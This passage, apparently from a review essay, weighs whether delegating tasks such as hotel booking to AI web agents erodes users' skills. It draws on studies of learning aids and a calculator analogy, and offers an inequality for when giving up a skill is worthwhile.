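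Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that present methods can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they can do alone, and experiments test this only in small groups and narrow settings. Fan proposes linking the records of people who consent to separate tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. For web agents, such a study might follow people who delegate their shopping for a year and then ask them to choose a product without help.

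Tools designed for teaching can improve learning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants in total. On average, the aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). Results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and the review rates the evidence as very uncertain. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews from 2025 also found mostly positive effects on knowledge, though one of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy.

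These results don't contradict the Trio trial, because a learning aid is meant to help a student understand more, while a web agent is meant to get the user a hotel room. The agent's designers have no particular reason to make the user think about hotels, and approval prompts already annoy people.

It may also matter whether people choose to use AI. In *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, people told to use a language model scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on decision-making autonomy than people who worked without one, while people who used one voluntarily did not score lower. Autonomy here means how much say people have in their work, not how good their judgement is. But the result is relevant to employers who require staff to use an agent, and it gives some support to letting users decide how much to delegate.

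### The comparison with calculators

Supporters of delegation can accept much of this evidence and still think delegation is worthwhile. People with calculators are slower at long division than their grandparents were, but few mind. They have lost a skill they rarely need and gained time to decide which calculations to do. Comparing hotels may be a similar skill. Someone who books two holidays a year may never have been very good at it, and could spend the evening on something they care about.

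*The calculator analogy* points out that the effects of calculators on learning depended heavily on teaching and context. The case for relying on a calculator also depends on the tool itself: it is almost always right, the user decides what to calculate before pressing a button, and nobody pays to influence the answer. Users can catch most typing errors with a rough estimate, which takes much less skill than the full calculation.

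Some of a web agent's work fits this description. The traveller can let it multiply €138 by three nights, then check the €414 total at a glance. The choice of hotel is harder to check, because the agent also decides what "near the centre" means and which pages to read, and the booking site may be steering it towards a sponsored room. To check the choice properly, the traveller would have to look for better hotels, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid.

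A simple inequality shows when giving up the skill makes sense. Let *s* be the value of the time saved on each task, *q* the chance that the agent makes a serious mistake, *m* the increase in the share of mistakes the user misses because they have lost the skill, and *h* the harm from a missed mistake. The exchange is worthwhile if

*s* > *q* × *m* × *h*.

For a calculator, *q* is close to zero, so losing the skill matters very little. For the non-refundable hotel, the invented values used earlier were €5 for the time saved and €414 for a wasted booking. In the study of silent coding errors, the gap between beginners and advanced programmers was 40 percentage points. If losing the ability to compare hotels made as much difference, the exchange would be worthwhile only if the agent went seriously wrong in fewer than about 3% of bookings (5 / (0.4 × 414)). The programming gap is based on a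 handful of people and may not apply to hotels, but the calculation shows that even a small error rate can outweigh a saving of a few minutes.

The inequality also supports full automation in some cases. If even skilled users miss most of an agent's mistakes, *m* is small and losing the skill makes little difference. *m* also falls if something other than the user can do the checking, such as a program that compares the dates and total on the confirmation page with the request. Being able to cancel a booking reduces *h*. As agents improve, *q* falls too, and letting the skill go becomes more reasonable.

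The comparison with calculators fails when users must still check the agent's work using a skill they have given up. Google advises users to monitor Gemini's browsing, which assumes they can recognise a bad purchase. In the Trio trial, the assistant reduced people's ability to find errors more than any other ability the quiz measured, and people who supervise AI-written code need that ability. Similarly, someone who has never compared hotels will have trouble knowing when to press "refuse".

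It is also hard to know whether *q* is small enough. Users discover a booking for the wrong week when they arrive at the hotel, but they may never learn that the agent overlooked a better option. Years of apparently good bookings could therefore persuade them that they no longer need the skill.

Users can keep practising some of their own judgement without doing everything themselves. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem or draft an answer, then check the facts with a search engine. Tools such as WebSeek and Cocoa, which let people steer which sources are used, also keep them in contact with the original material. However, the study of Cocoa didn't test whether users became better at choosing papers on their own.
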